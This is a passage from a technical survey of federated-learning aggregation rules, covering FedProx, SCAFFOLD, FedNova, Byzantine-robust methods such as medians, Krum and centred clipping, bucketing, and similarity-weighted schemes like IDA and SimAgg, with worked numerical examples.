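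With the proportions above, 20 rounds and a probability of 99%, their condition requires just under 100 clients per round. That is feasible with a million phones. With 33 institutions it means using all of them, which is stricter than necessary because the ten divergent institutions can never be a majority of 20. Drawing 12 clients instead of 6 lowers the chance of a divergent majority from 5.3% to 1.3% per round.

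### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed three methods that are still standard baselines. They change how clients train or how the server scales their updates, but none gives a client less weight because its update is unlike the others.

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) introduced FedProx, in which each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$, for moving away from the shared model $w_t$. In the example of the flat and steep clients, if each client trains to convergence in every round, $\lambda=1$ moves the final model from 5 to 6.43, and $\lambda=9$ moves it to 8.33. But each round covers only 30% of the remaining distance with $\lambda=9$, compared with 70% with $\lambda=1$. Wang's 2026 analysis shows that plain local training with fewer or smaller steps can match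 FedProx's worst-case trade-off between speed and error on quadratic losses.

FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices. Its best-known result is an average accuracy gain of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in highly heterogeneous settings, from tests in which 90% of the chosen devices were too slow to finish and FedAvg discarded their work. Li and colleagues used training curves to separate the effects of the two changes, and found that accepting partial work helped by itself and that the penalty often helped further.

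SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Client $i$ keeps an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates, and the client replaces its gradient $g_i$ with $g_i-c_i+c$. At the joint minimum of 9, the flat client's gradient is 9, the steep client's is −9 and the average is 0. With accurate estimates, both corrected gradients are zero, so neither client moves away. The correction also makes training less sensitive to which clients take part. In the EMNIST tests with sorted labels and five local passes, SCAFFOLD needed 152 rounds, compared with 428 for FedAvg. But it roughly doubles the communication, and clients must store their estimates between rounds. A stored estimate is of little use on a phone that takes part only once.

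FedNova corrects for unequal numbers of steps by dividing each client's update by the number of steps the client took. It then averages the results with the intended weights $p_i$ and multiplies by the average number of steps so that training doesn't slow down. In the example with one fast client and nine slow ones, the model then settles at 1. Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10 images split among 16 clients at $\alpha=0.1$, where a client's two passes over its data took between 16 and 408 steps. Accuracy rose from 60.7% with FedAvg to 66.3% with FedNova, and from 65.3% to 73.3% when the clients used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

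All three methods still end with an average, so their breakdown point is still zero, and a malicious client can ignore the prescribed training and send any update. They also don't settle how much a client with rare data should count. SCAFFOLD and FedNova aim to restore each client's influence to its intended weight, even if the client's optimum is far from everyone else's.

No method was consistently best in *Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), which compared six methods on medical data such as scans, heart recordings and reports. In 16 tests with artificial non-IID splits, FedProx came first seven times, FedAvg three times, and SCAFFOLD and FedNova twice each. Many of the differences were small, but on one retrieval task with three clients at $\alpha=0.2$, FedAvg's accuracy was 33%, while SCAFFOLD's and FedNova's were below 12%. FedNova also used a different local optimiser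 from the others, so its results don't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

In *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026), FedProx had the lowest average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in 34 of 36 sets of results. A review, *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026), ranks SCAFFOLD highest for accuracy and for coping with non-IID data. But in *FedIncome* (2026), which estimates loan applicants' incomes, SCAFFOLD did much worse than the other methods over ten rounds with only some clients taking part, while FedNova and FedAvg did best. Ten rounds may be too few for SCAFFOLD's estimates to become useful.

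Given these mixed results, similarity weighting needs to be compared with other baselines as well as FedAvg. For example, if a new rule beats FedAvg when clients take very different numbers of steps, FedNova might have achieved the same gain without giving any client less weight for being unusual.

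## Medians, Krum and clipping, and what they do to honest clients

FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova all end with an average, so one client can still move the result any distance. Robust aggregation rules replace the average to prevent that. Many of them come from work on faulty or hostile machines, which assumes that the honest machines hold similar data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which proposed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, assumes that all examples come from one distribution and that every machine gets an equal share. Under those assumptions, an update far from the others is suspicious. When clients have different data, a rule that limits the influence of distant updates will also limit some honest clients.

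### Four rules

Here $n$ is the number of clients, and a bad client is one whose update the server would leave out if it could identify that client.

The coordinate-wise median sets each model parameter to the median of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops the $q$ largest and the $q$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The server chooses $q$, the number of bad clients the method should tolerate.

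The geometric median treats each update as a whole and is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to the updates, $\sum_i\|v-\Delta_i\|$. The uniform average minimises the total *squared* distance, so a client's pull on it grows with distance, whereas every client pulls equally hard on the geometric median. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so RFA (robust federated averaging) approximates it by averaging the updates several times, each time weighting them in inverse proportion to their distance from the previous result.

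Krum scores each client's update by summing its squared distances to the $n-q-2$ nearest updates, then returns the single update with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages several low-scoring updates. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum because it performs better, and the 2026 paper *Byzantine Machine Learning* gives the first proof that it is robust.

Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ of the average, such as the previous round's result, and computes

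$$v+\frac1n\sum_i(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_i-v\|}\right).$$

An update within the radius $\tau$ of the guess counts in full. If an update is further away, the rule shortens its distance to $\tau$, so no client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$.

The five clients from the previous section sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0. The table shows what each rule returns, and what happens if the last client sends 496 instead.

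| Rule | Last client sends 6 | Last client sends 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 2.0 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum with $q=1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centred clipping around 1.0, $\tau=0.5$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Centred clipping around 1.0, $\tau=10$ | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The two medians agree because they are identical when the updates are single numbers. The Krum scores are 0.01 for the two clients at 1.0, 0.02 for those at 1.1 and 0.9, and 49.01 for the client at 6. The result of clipping depends heavily on the radius $\tau$. With $\tau=10$, clipping leaves the 6 unchanged and gives the same result as the average.

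With more parameters, the medians can differ a lot. Suppose three clients each change a different parameter by 1, so their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average and the geometric median are both (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and Krum returns one of the three updates. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because each parameter is unchanged in two of the three updates, so the model stays the same even though every client's update would change it.

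None of these definitions uses the clients' numbers of examples, so they are alternatives to the uniform average more than to FedAvg, which weights clients by those numbers. When clients differ in size, comparing one of these methods with FedAvg also tests the effect of changing the weights.

### When every client is honest

Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example in which robust rules fail without any bad clients. Nearly equal numbers of clients hold +1 and −1, so the true mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1.

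In an example with eleven clients, six hold the value +1 and five hold −1, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between its value and the model $\theta$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 1/11$, or about 0.09. If the model starts at 0 and the clients train fully, six send an update of +1 and five send −1. Both medians return +1, and so does Krum, which always selects one of the clients' updates. The model then stays at +1 because six of the eleven clients now send updates of zero. The average loss there is 0.91, compared with 0.50 at $\theta = 1/11$, and all of it comes from the five clients at −1. If one of the six had held −1 instead, the model would have ended up at −1.

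Clipping can avoid this, but only with a large enough radius. If the server clips around zero with $\tau=2$, it never shortens an update near the best model, and training settles at 0.09. With $\tau=0.5$, the six clients largely outweigh the others, and training settles at 0.58. As the radius shrinks further, the result approaches that of the geometric median.

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the rules on MNIST digits without bad clients. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among 20 clients (the appendix lists 24). As a result, about half of the clients had only the most common digit, and all the images of the seven rarest digits fit on two or three clients. Each client computed one gradient per round on a small batch, so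 client drift did not affect the results. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID clients | Accuracy, non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |

The figures for Krum and the medians are misleadingly high, because a model that recognised only the three most common digits would be right about 88% of the time, and one that recognised only two would be right 75% of the time. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

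A client with no images of the digit 9 trains the model to lower its score for 9 on all its images, and only clients that have 9s raise it. If 18 of 20 clients have none, the median of all 20 updates also lowers the score, and the two clients with 9s have no effect on it. With the average, those two clients can still raise the score, because their gradients for 9 grow as the model gets worse at recognizing it, while the other clients' gradients shrink.

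Clipping did as well as averaging, but the clipping radius was 10, and perhaps hardly any honest gradient was that far from the guess. If so, the two rules were nearly the same in this test.

A group of clients can exploit the preference for the majority without sending anything unusual. In another test, the digits were equally common, and 5 of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. With non-IID clients, accuracy was 92.7% for the average and 91.5% for clipping, but 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for Krum. No test of individual updates could have caught the five, since their updates were identical to an honest client's.

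### Why tolerance has a price

These failures might seem to be flaws of particular rules that a better design would avoid. A standard definition of robustness shows that part of the cost is unavoidable. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced the definition. Suppose at most $q$ of $n$ clients are bad. The server doesn't know which, so any group $S$ of $n-q$ clients might be the honest ones. A rule is robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if its result $R$ satisfies

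$$\|R-\bar\Delta_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\|^2$$

for every such group, where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the group's average. In other words, the squared error must be at most $\kappa$ times the variance within the group.

With the eleven clients, any rule that meets this definition and tolerates five bad clients must return exactly +1, whatever its formula. This is because the six clients at +1 might be the honest ones, and they agree exactly, so their variance is zero. If all eleven clients are in fact honest, the result is wrong by 10/11, almost a full standard deviation of the clients' values. Clipping with a large fixed radius avoids this error because it doesn't meet the definition. Five bad clients could move its result away from the value on which six honest clients agree.

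Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the more bad clients a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. For a rule that tolerates $q$ bad clients out of $n$, the smallest possible coefficient on that error is $q/(n-q)$. With eleven clients, this is 1/10 for $q=1$ and 5/6 for $q=5$. The coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 5/6 with eleven clients, so no rule that tolerates five bad clients has a better worst case.

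Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend this to situations with some bad clients, but fewer than the rule allows for. If $f$ clients are bad, the coefficient cannot be lower than

$$\frac{q}{n-f-q},$$

and they show that a combination of Krum with another step comes within a constant factor of it. If the server sets $q$ too low, there may be no limit on the error at all.

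They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients of equal size. Some runs had no bad clients, and in others four clients sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy for five values of $q$.

| $q$ | No bad clients, $\alpha=0.1$ | No bad clients, $\alpha=10$ | Four bad clients, $\alpha=0.1$ | Four bad clients, $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
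| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing, so the average was useless with four bad clients. When every client was honest and their data were similar ($\alpha=10$), protection lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, even at $q=7$. At $\alpha=0.1$, it lowered accuracy by 22.2 points, and most of that loss had already happened at $q=2$.

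At $\alpha=0.1$ and $q=4$, the model was more accurate with four bad clients (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), although the bad clients contributed nothing useful. This is probably because the trimmed mean always drops eight of the sixteen values. When four clients send extreme noise, four of the dropped values are theirs, so the mean keeps eight of the twelve honest values, compared with eight of sixteen when every client is honest. At $\alpha=1$, where losing honest values matters less, accuracy was higher without bad clients.

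A server that doesn't know how many clients are bad has to guess, and guessing too low can ruin the model. Guessing too high is safer, but when clients are very different, it removes much of the benefit of federated learning.

### Mixing updates before applying a rule

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to reduce the harm these rules do to honest clients. Each round, the server shuffles the clients at random, divides them into buckets of $s$ clients, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies a robust rule to those averages.

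Suppose 1,000 clients hold +1 and −1 in equal numbers. In buckets of two, about half of the pairs contain one client of each kind and average 0, a quarter average +1 and a quarter −1. The median of the buckets is then 0, which is the true mean. In general, bucketing divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$. Because the buckets change every round, a rare client also has a chance to influence the result through different partners, when it would otherwise be outvoted every round.

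The drawback is that one bad client distorts the average of its whole bucket. Suppose two of the five clients in the earlier example send 6, and the others send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The median of the five updates is 1.1. If the server randomly splits the clients into two buckets of two and a bucket of one, the two bad clients land in different buckets four times out of five. Two of the three buckets are then bad, and the median of the bucket averages is about 3.5. Bucketing can multiply the fraction of bad inputs by up to $s$, so a rule that could withstand any fraction of bad clients under one half may withstand only a quarter with buckets of two.

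Karimireddy and colleagues suggest the largest bucket size that keeps the fraction of bad buckets within what the rule tolerates. If there are no bad clients, all updates can go into a single bucket, and the rule becomes the average. In their tests, buckets of two were usually enough to make a large difference:

| Rule | All honest, without buckets | All honest, buckets of two | Five copying clients, without buckets | Five copying clients, buckets of two |
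|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Even with buckets, none of the rules clearly beat the plain average, which scored 98.7% and 92.7%. These tests show how much of the damage bucketing repairs, but the reason to use a robust rule has to come from other situations, in which the average fails.

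Krum selects one client per round, so its choices also show directly whose updates get through. In a test with 20 clients, a few of which had trained on wrong labels, Krum without bucketing almost always selected one of the bad clients. One reason may be that the bad clients had access to the whole dataset, while each honest client had only a small range of digits, which would make the bad clients the most typical by Krum's measure. With bucketing, Krum's choices were spread more evenly.

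*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which does not use random buckets. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-q$ updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule. With the eleven clients and $q=2$, each update at +1 becomes the average of six +1s and three −1s, which is 0.33. Each update at −1 becomes −0.11. The median is then 0.33, which is still too high but much closer to 0.09 than before. With $q=5$, the server averages each +1 only with other +1s, so the median is +1 again, as the definition of robustness requires.

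Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that the known guarantee for nearest-neighbour mixing improves on the original rule only if the fraction of bad clients is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always less than one ninth. Mixing may still help with more bad clients, but this guarantee doesn't show it.

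### What no rule can avoid

Better rules can reduce the error, but with heterogeneous clients they can't remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if a fraction $\delta$ of the clients may be bad, every algorithm has an error of at least order $\delta G^2$ in some case, where $G^2$ bounds the honest clients' heterogeneity. More rounds or more data per gradient can't lower this bound, because the proof uses two situations that the server can't distinguish.

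Allouah and colleagues made this limit more precise with the looser bound on heterogeneity, $G^2+B^2\|\nabla\bar F(w)\|^2$, in which $B$ sets how fast the clients' gradients may move apart as the average gradient grows. If the honest clients' average loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)} .$$

In the example of the ten clinics, nine hold the value 0 and one holds 10, and the server knows only that exactly one is bad. If the bad clinic is the one with 10, the best model for the other nine is 0. If it is one of the others, the honest nine include the clinic with 10, and their best model is 10/9. The model halfway between, 5/9, has an excess loss of 0.154 in both cases, and every other model does worse in one of them. Every loss has curvature 1, so $\mu=1$ and $B=0$, and $G^2$ is about 9.88. With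 these values, the formula also gives 0.154.

The formula also has a breakdown point. As $f/n$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

the denominator goes to zero and the error grows without limit. With $B=0$ the breakdown point is the familiar one half, but it falls as $B$ rises. With $B=1$ it is one third, so among 30 clients the largest tolerable number of bad ones drops from 14 to 9.

When some clients' losses barely depend on the model, the server may be unable to tell which client is bad. Suppose there are four clients, one of them bad. One client's loss is lowest at 0, another's is lowest at $z$ and equally steep, and the other two have flat losses. If the client at $z$ is bad, the best model is 0, and if the client at 0 is bad, the best model is $z$. The flat losses don't favor either model, and $z$ can be arbitrarily large, so the server's error can be too.

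In either case, the three honest clients have gradients of $g$, 0 and 0 for some $g$. Their average is $g/3$ and their heterogeneity is $2g^2/9$, which is twice the square of the average. So $B^2=2$ and the breakdown point is 1/4, which means one bad client among four is enough to reach it. A majority of honest clients is therefore not sufficient. The honest clients with nonzero gradients for a given parameter must also outnumber the bad ones, and for a rare class there may be very few of them.

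Allouah and colleagues saw robust rules fail at about this point on MNIST. They trained a simple classifier with ten honest clients, each with images of a single digit, and added between one and nine bad clients that sent reversed gradients. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, each with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were bad, which here means four bad clients. This is hard to explain if the breakdown point is one half, though it doesn't prove that $B^2$ was 2.

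If one model can fit all honest clients, then $G=0$, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum despite bad clients, as long as $B^2$ and the fraction of bad clients are small enough. They also measured $B^2$ and found that it fell as networks got wider. A larger model may therefore rely less on the aggregation rule for protection, provided that the clients' labels don't contradict one another.

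### The clipping radius

Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centred clipping in practice because it performed best in their tests. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the radius. The right value depends on how far apart the honest updates are, which changes during training and can't be measured by the server without knowing which clients are honest. They used a radius of 10, or $10/(1-\beta)$ when clients used momentum $\beta$, which makes updates longer. This worked well up to $\beta=0.9$, but at 0.99 it failed when some clients had wrong labels.

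Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, studied a related form of clipping, in which the server shortens long gradients before applying another robust rule. They found that a fixed threshold helped against some attacks but had no effect or did harm against others, and they propose a threshold that adapts to the gradients.

Even an ideal radius leaves some error. Wang, Sheng and colleagues show that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to the radius and in proportion to the distance beyond it. A distant client thus keeps a constant pull. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients are far away in the same direction, and the server uses the radius that the theory prescribes, the squared error is

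$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 10% of such clients, the result is off by about 0.35 standard deviations, and with 30% by 0.87. The error disappears only if the honest clients agree or the outliers cancel out.

They propose a truncated-quadratic loss instead, which stops growing at the radius, so a client beyond it has no influence on the result. In the five-client example with a guess of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, this gives 1.0, while clipping gives 1.1. In most of their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new rule did better than its competitors.

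The factor $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ is the smallest coefficient that any rule can guarantee when a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is bad. The truncated loss does better than clipping when the distant clients are bad, but it is less clearly an improvement for honest clients. If a distant client is an honest hospital with rare patients, clipping still lets it move the model a little, while the truncated loss excludes it.

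### When the plain average is more robust

So far, we have assumed that bad clients can send anything. Clients with wrong labels are less dangerous, because they still train as instructed on real inputs. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the plain average can then be a better choice than robust aggregators.

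Their key assumption is that a bad client's gradient is always within some distance $A$ of the honest average. They prove that this holds for a simple classifier whatever the labels are, because the size of the inputs limits the size of the gradient. The pull formula then implies that bad clients with a total weight of $\delta$ can move the average by at most $\delta A$, so the squared error in the gradient is at most $\delta^2A^2$.

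The error of a robust rule depends on $\xi$, the largest distance of an honest client's gradient from the honest average. When clients have IID data, $\xi$ is small, clients with wrong labels stand out, and a robust rule can do better than plain averaging. When each client has only one class, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$. A client with wrong labels is then no more unusual than the honest ones, so limiting the influence of outliers helps little, and the robust rule's own errors remain.

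Peng and colleagues compare the errors that remain after long training in this heterogeneous case. The table also gives the values for 10% and 30% bad clients, in units of $\xi^2$. The FABA rule repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average.

| Rule | Order of the error | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
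| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower bound for any rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The average matches the lower bound at every fraction of bad clients. The numbers are upper bounds without their constants, so they show how the errors grow but don't predict actual results. If anything, the comparison favors the trimmed mean, because its full bound contains another factor that can be as large as the number of honest clients.

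Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. In one version, that client changed every label $b$ to $9-b$. In the other, it used whichever label was least likely under the current model. They compared the average with the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels.

With IID clients and a simple classifier on MNIST, the robust rules all stayed close to the result without a bad client, and the average was noticeably less accurate. At $\alpha=1$, FABA and LFighter did best. When each client had a single class, the average did best, although every method did worse than training without a bad client. The average also did best on single-class clients with neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean failed.

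Some of the loss with single-class clients was unavoidable. The bad client had the only examples of its class, so once it had changed all their labels, no rule could have taught the model that class. The split is also extreme. In further MNIST experiments, Peng and colleagues varied both the heterogeneity and the chance that the bad client flipped a label. The average performed best at every flipping rate for $\alpha=0.01$, and up to a rate of 80% for $\alpha=0.03$. At $\alpha=0.01$, it led even when no labels were flipped, so part of its lead came from avoiding the harm that robust rules do to honest clients.

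Peng and colleagues recommend the average if clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or if the harm from wrong labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. This advice depends on their assumption about bad clients, since one client that sends an arbitrary update makes $A$ unlimited. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) similarly finds that, with robust rules, arbitrary failures can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can. A group of hospitals that know one another and run the same software might reasonably worry more about wrong labels than about arbitrary updates, but the operator of an open network of phones has much less reason to assume that every client will follow the procedure.

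## Weighting clients by their distance to the average

A server can change the weights in the average instead of replacing the average. Similarity weighting gives a client more weight the closer its update is to a reference point, and the simplest reference point is the average. The server averages the updates, measures how far each update is from that average, and then averages again with less weight on the distant ones.

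Two methods from medical imaging, Inverse Distance Aggregation (IDA) and similarity weighted aggregation (SimAgg), weight clients by their distance to the average. They measure distance in much the same way but treat the amount of data differently, and this difference can affect the result more than the distances do.

### Inverse Distance Aggregation

Yeganeh, Farshad and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Distance Aggregation for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, proposed IDA for settings such as hospitals with different scanners. In each round, the server does the following:

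1. It averages the clients' models to get $\bar w$.
2. It measures each client's distance from $\bar w$ with the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all parameters.
3. It gives client $k$ the weight

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\bar w-w_k\|_1},\qquad Z=\sum_i\frac{1}{\|\bar w-w_i\|_1}.$$

4. It averages the models again with these weights.

Dividing by $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. A small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero if a client's model equals the average. All clients start the round from the same model, so the distances are the same whether the server compares models or updates.

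The five clients from the earlier sections sent updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0, with an average of 2.0. IDA weights them like this:

| Update | Distance from 2.0 | Inverse distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.234 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.260 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.213 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.234 |
| 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.059 |

The outlier's weight falls from 0.20 to about 0.06, and the result falls from 2.0 to about 1.30. The outlier still affects the other clients' weights because it has raised the average from which distances are measured. The client at 1.1 gets the most weight only because it is closest to that raised average.

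A large outlier pulls the reference point further if the average is weighted by client size. Yeganeh and colleagues describe the reference point as the average model of all clients but do not specify whether that average is uniform. Suppose the client at 6.0 holds half of the data. The size-weighted average is then 3.5, which is 2.5 from the outlier and between 2.4 and 2.6 from each of the other clients. IDA would give all five clients almost the same weight, and the result would be 2.0 instead of 1.30. The calculations below use a uniform average as the reference point.

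IDA alone ignores the number of examples each client has. Yeganeh and colleagues combine it with other weights by multiplying them and normalising again. In their "IDA + FedAvg" version, a client's weight is proportional to its number of examples divided by its distance. Another version multiplies the IDA weight by the inverse of the client's training accuracy, so a client with 60% accuracy gets one and a half times the weight of a client with 90% at the same distance. This is meant to reduce the influence of models that have overfitted their own data.

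### SimAgg and the amount of data

SimAgg adds the data weight instead of multiplying by it. Khan, Jafaritadi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Weight Aggregation in Federated Learning for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, introduced the method for the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition on outlining brain tumours in scans. The formulas below follow *Election of Collaborators via Reinforcement Learning for Federated Brain Tumor Segmentation*, a later paper from the same group. If $p_c$ is client $c$'s value for a set of parameters and $\hat p$ is the uniform average over the clients in the round, the similarity weight is

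$$s_c=\frac{\sum_i\|p_i-\hat p\|}{\|p_c-\hat p\|+\epsilon},\qquad u_c=\frac{s_c}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

The numerator of $s_c$ is the same for every client, so it cancels out in $u_c$. What remains is the inverse distance, as in IDA. The server then calculates a data weight and combines the two:

$$v_c=\frac{N_c}{\sum_i N_i},\qquad w_c=\frac{u_c+v_c}{\sum_i(u_i+v_i)},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of examples. The similarity weights add up to one and so do the data weights, so the last denominator is always 2, and

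$$w_c=\frac{u_c+v_c}{2}.$$

SimAgg's result is exactly halfway between those of inverse-distance weighting and FedAvg, so a client with half of the data keeps at least a quarter of the weight, however far it is from the others.

*Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2026) presents DP-SimAgg, a newer version of the method that adds privacy noise to the aggregated model. Its algorithm adds $s_c$ to the data weight without first turning it into $u_c$. With $n$ clients, the values of $s_c$ add up to at least $n^2$ (ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$), because the mean of the distances times the mean of their inverses is never less than one. In a round with six clients, as in the paper's tests, the sum is at least 36.

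The relative importance of the two terms then depends on the scale of the data weights. If these are shares that add up to one, they account for at most 1/37 of the total, or 2.7%, and the method is almost pure inverse-distance weighting. If they are numbers of patients, the data term usually dominates. The tests divide 1,251 patients among 33 institutions, so six institutions together have about 228 patients on average, and the data term could supply up to 86% of the total. The algorithm takes the weights from OpenFL, the software it runs on, and an example in OpenFL's *Override Aggregation Function* describes them as "equal to data parts", which suggests that they are shares.

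The table compares the versions on the five clients, first with equal amounts of data and then with half the data on the outlier. It leaves out DP-SimAgg's noise.

| Rule | Outlier's weight, equal data | Result | Outlier's weight, half of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| IDA | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.06 | 1.30 |
| IDA multiplied by size weights | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
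| SimAgg, both terms normalised | 0.13 | 1.65 | 0.28 | 2.40 |
| DP-SimAgg, data weights as shares | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.07 | 1.36 |
| DP-SimAgg, data weights as counts (1,000 examples) | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 3.43 |

This detail determines whether similarity weighting removes most of the outlier's influence or hardly changes FedAvg. Anyone who reimplements SimAgg from a description or compares test results from different versions needs to check it.

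### Norms and tensors

DP-SimAgg uses the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. IDA uses the $\ell_1$ norm, which penalizes small differences in many parameters more than the Euclidean norm does. Suppose one client differs from the average by 4 in a single parameter, and another by 1 in each of 16 parameters. Their Euclidean distances are both 4, so they get equal weights. Their $\ell_1$ distances are 4 and 16, so IDA gives the second client a quarter of the first client's weight.

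SimAgg also weights clients separately for each tensor, a block of parameters such as the weights of one layer, because OpenFL calls the aggregation function on each tensor separately. A client can therefore have a low weight in one layer and a normal weight in another, whereas IDA gives it a single weight for the whole model.

If each client has a single weight for all layers, a large layer can hide an outlier in a small one. Suppose the five clients differ in one layer as before, but each is also 100 away from the average in a much larger layer. IDA adds up the distances, which gives 101.0, 100.9, 101.1, 101.0 and 104.0. The outlier's weight is then 19.5%, almost the same as in a uniform average. With a separate weight for each layer, it would be 5.9% in the small layer and 20% in the large one.

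Weighting clients separately in each layer mixes them in different proportions across the new model, although each client trained its layers to work together. This is probably a minor problem when all clients have just started from the same model, and a larger one after long local training.

In *Election of Collaborators via Reinforcement Learning for Federated Brain Tumor Segmentation*, the server applied the weighting rule only to the 118 of 318 tensors whose names contained "weight" or "bias", and used FedAvg for the other 200.

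### RegSimAgg and HSimAgg

For the 2022 FeTS challenge, the group behind SimAgg added a regularisation step and called the result RegSimAgg. It divides every client's weight by the same number $r$, and the printed formula for the new model also divides by the number of clients $|C|$:

$$p^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c}\frac{w_c}{r}\,p_c .$$

Neither division changes the clients' relative weights. If the server normalises the weights afterwards, both cancel out and the result is the same as SimAgg's. If it doesn't, and the weights add up to less than one, the model's parameters shrink towards zero. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* that a little shrinking can improve performance on new data, as weight decay does, a standard technique for keeping parameters small. But with five clients, the factor $1/|C|$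 alone would cut every parameter to a fifth of its value in every round, which would make any model useless. The factor is therefore probably a mistake in the formula, or the code normalises the weights later.

Khan, Kontio and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Engine Driven Client Selection in Federated Brain Tumor Segmentation*, introduced the harmonic variant, HSimAgg. They describe its weights as based on "harmonic similarity", but the weights are the same as SimAgg's. Only the last step is new:

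$$p^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/p_i}\cdot\sum_i w_ip_i .$$

The first factor is a weighted harmonic mean of the clients' parameters, and the second is the ordinary weighted average. The method can't be meant to return their product, because if every client sent a parameter of 0.1, the new value would be 0.01.

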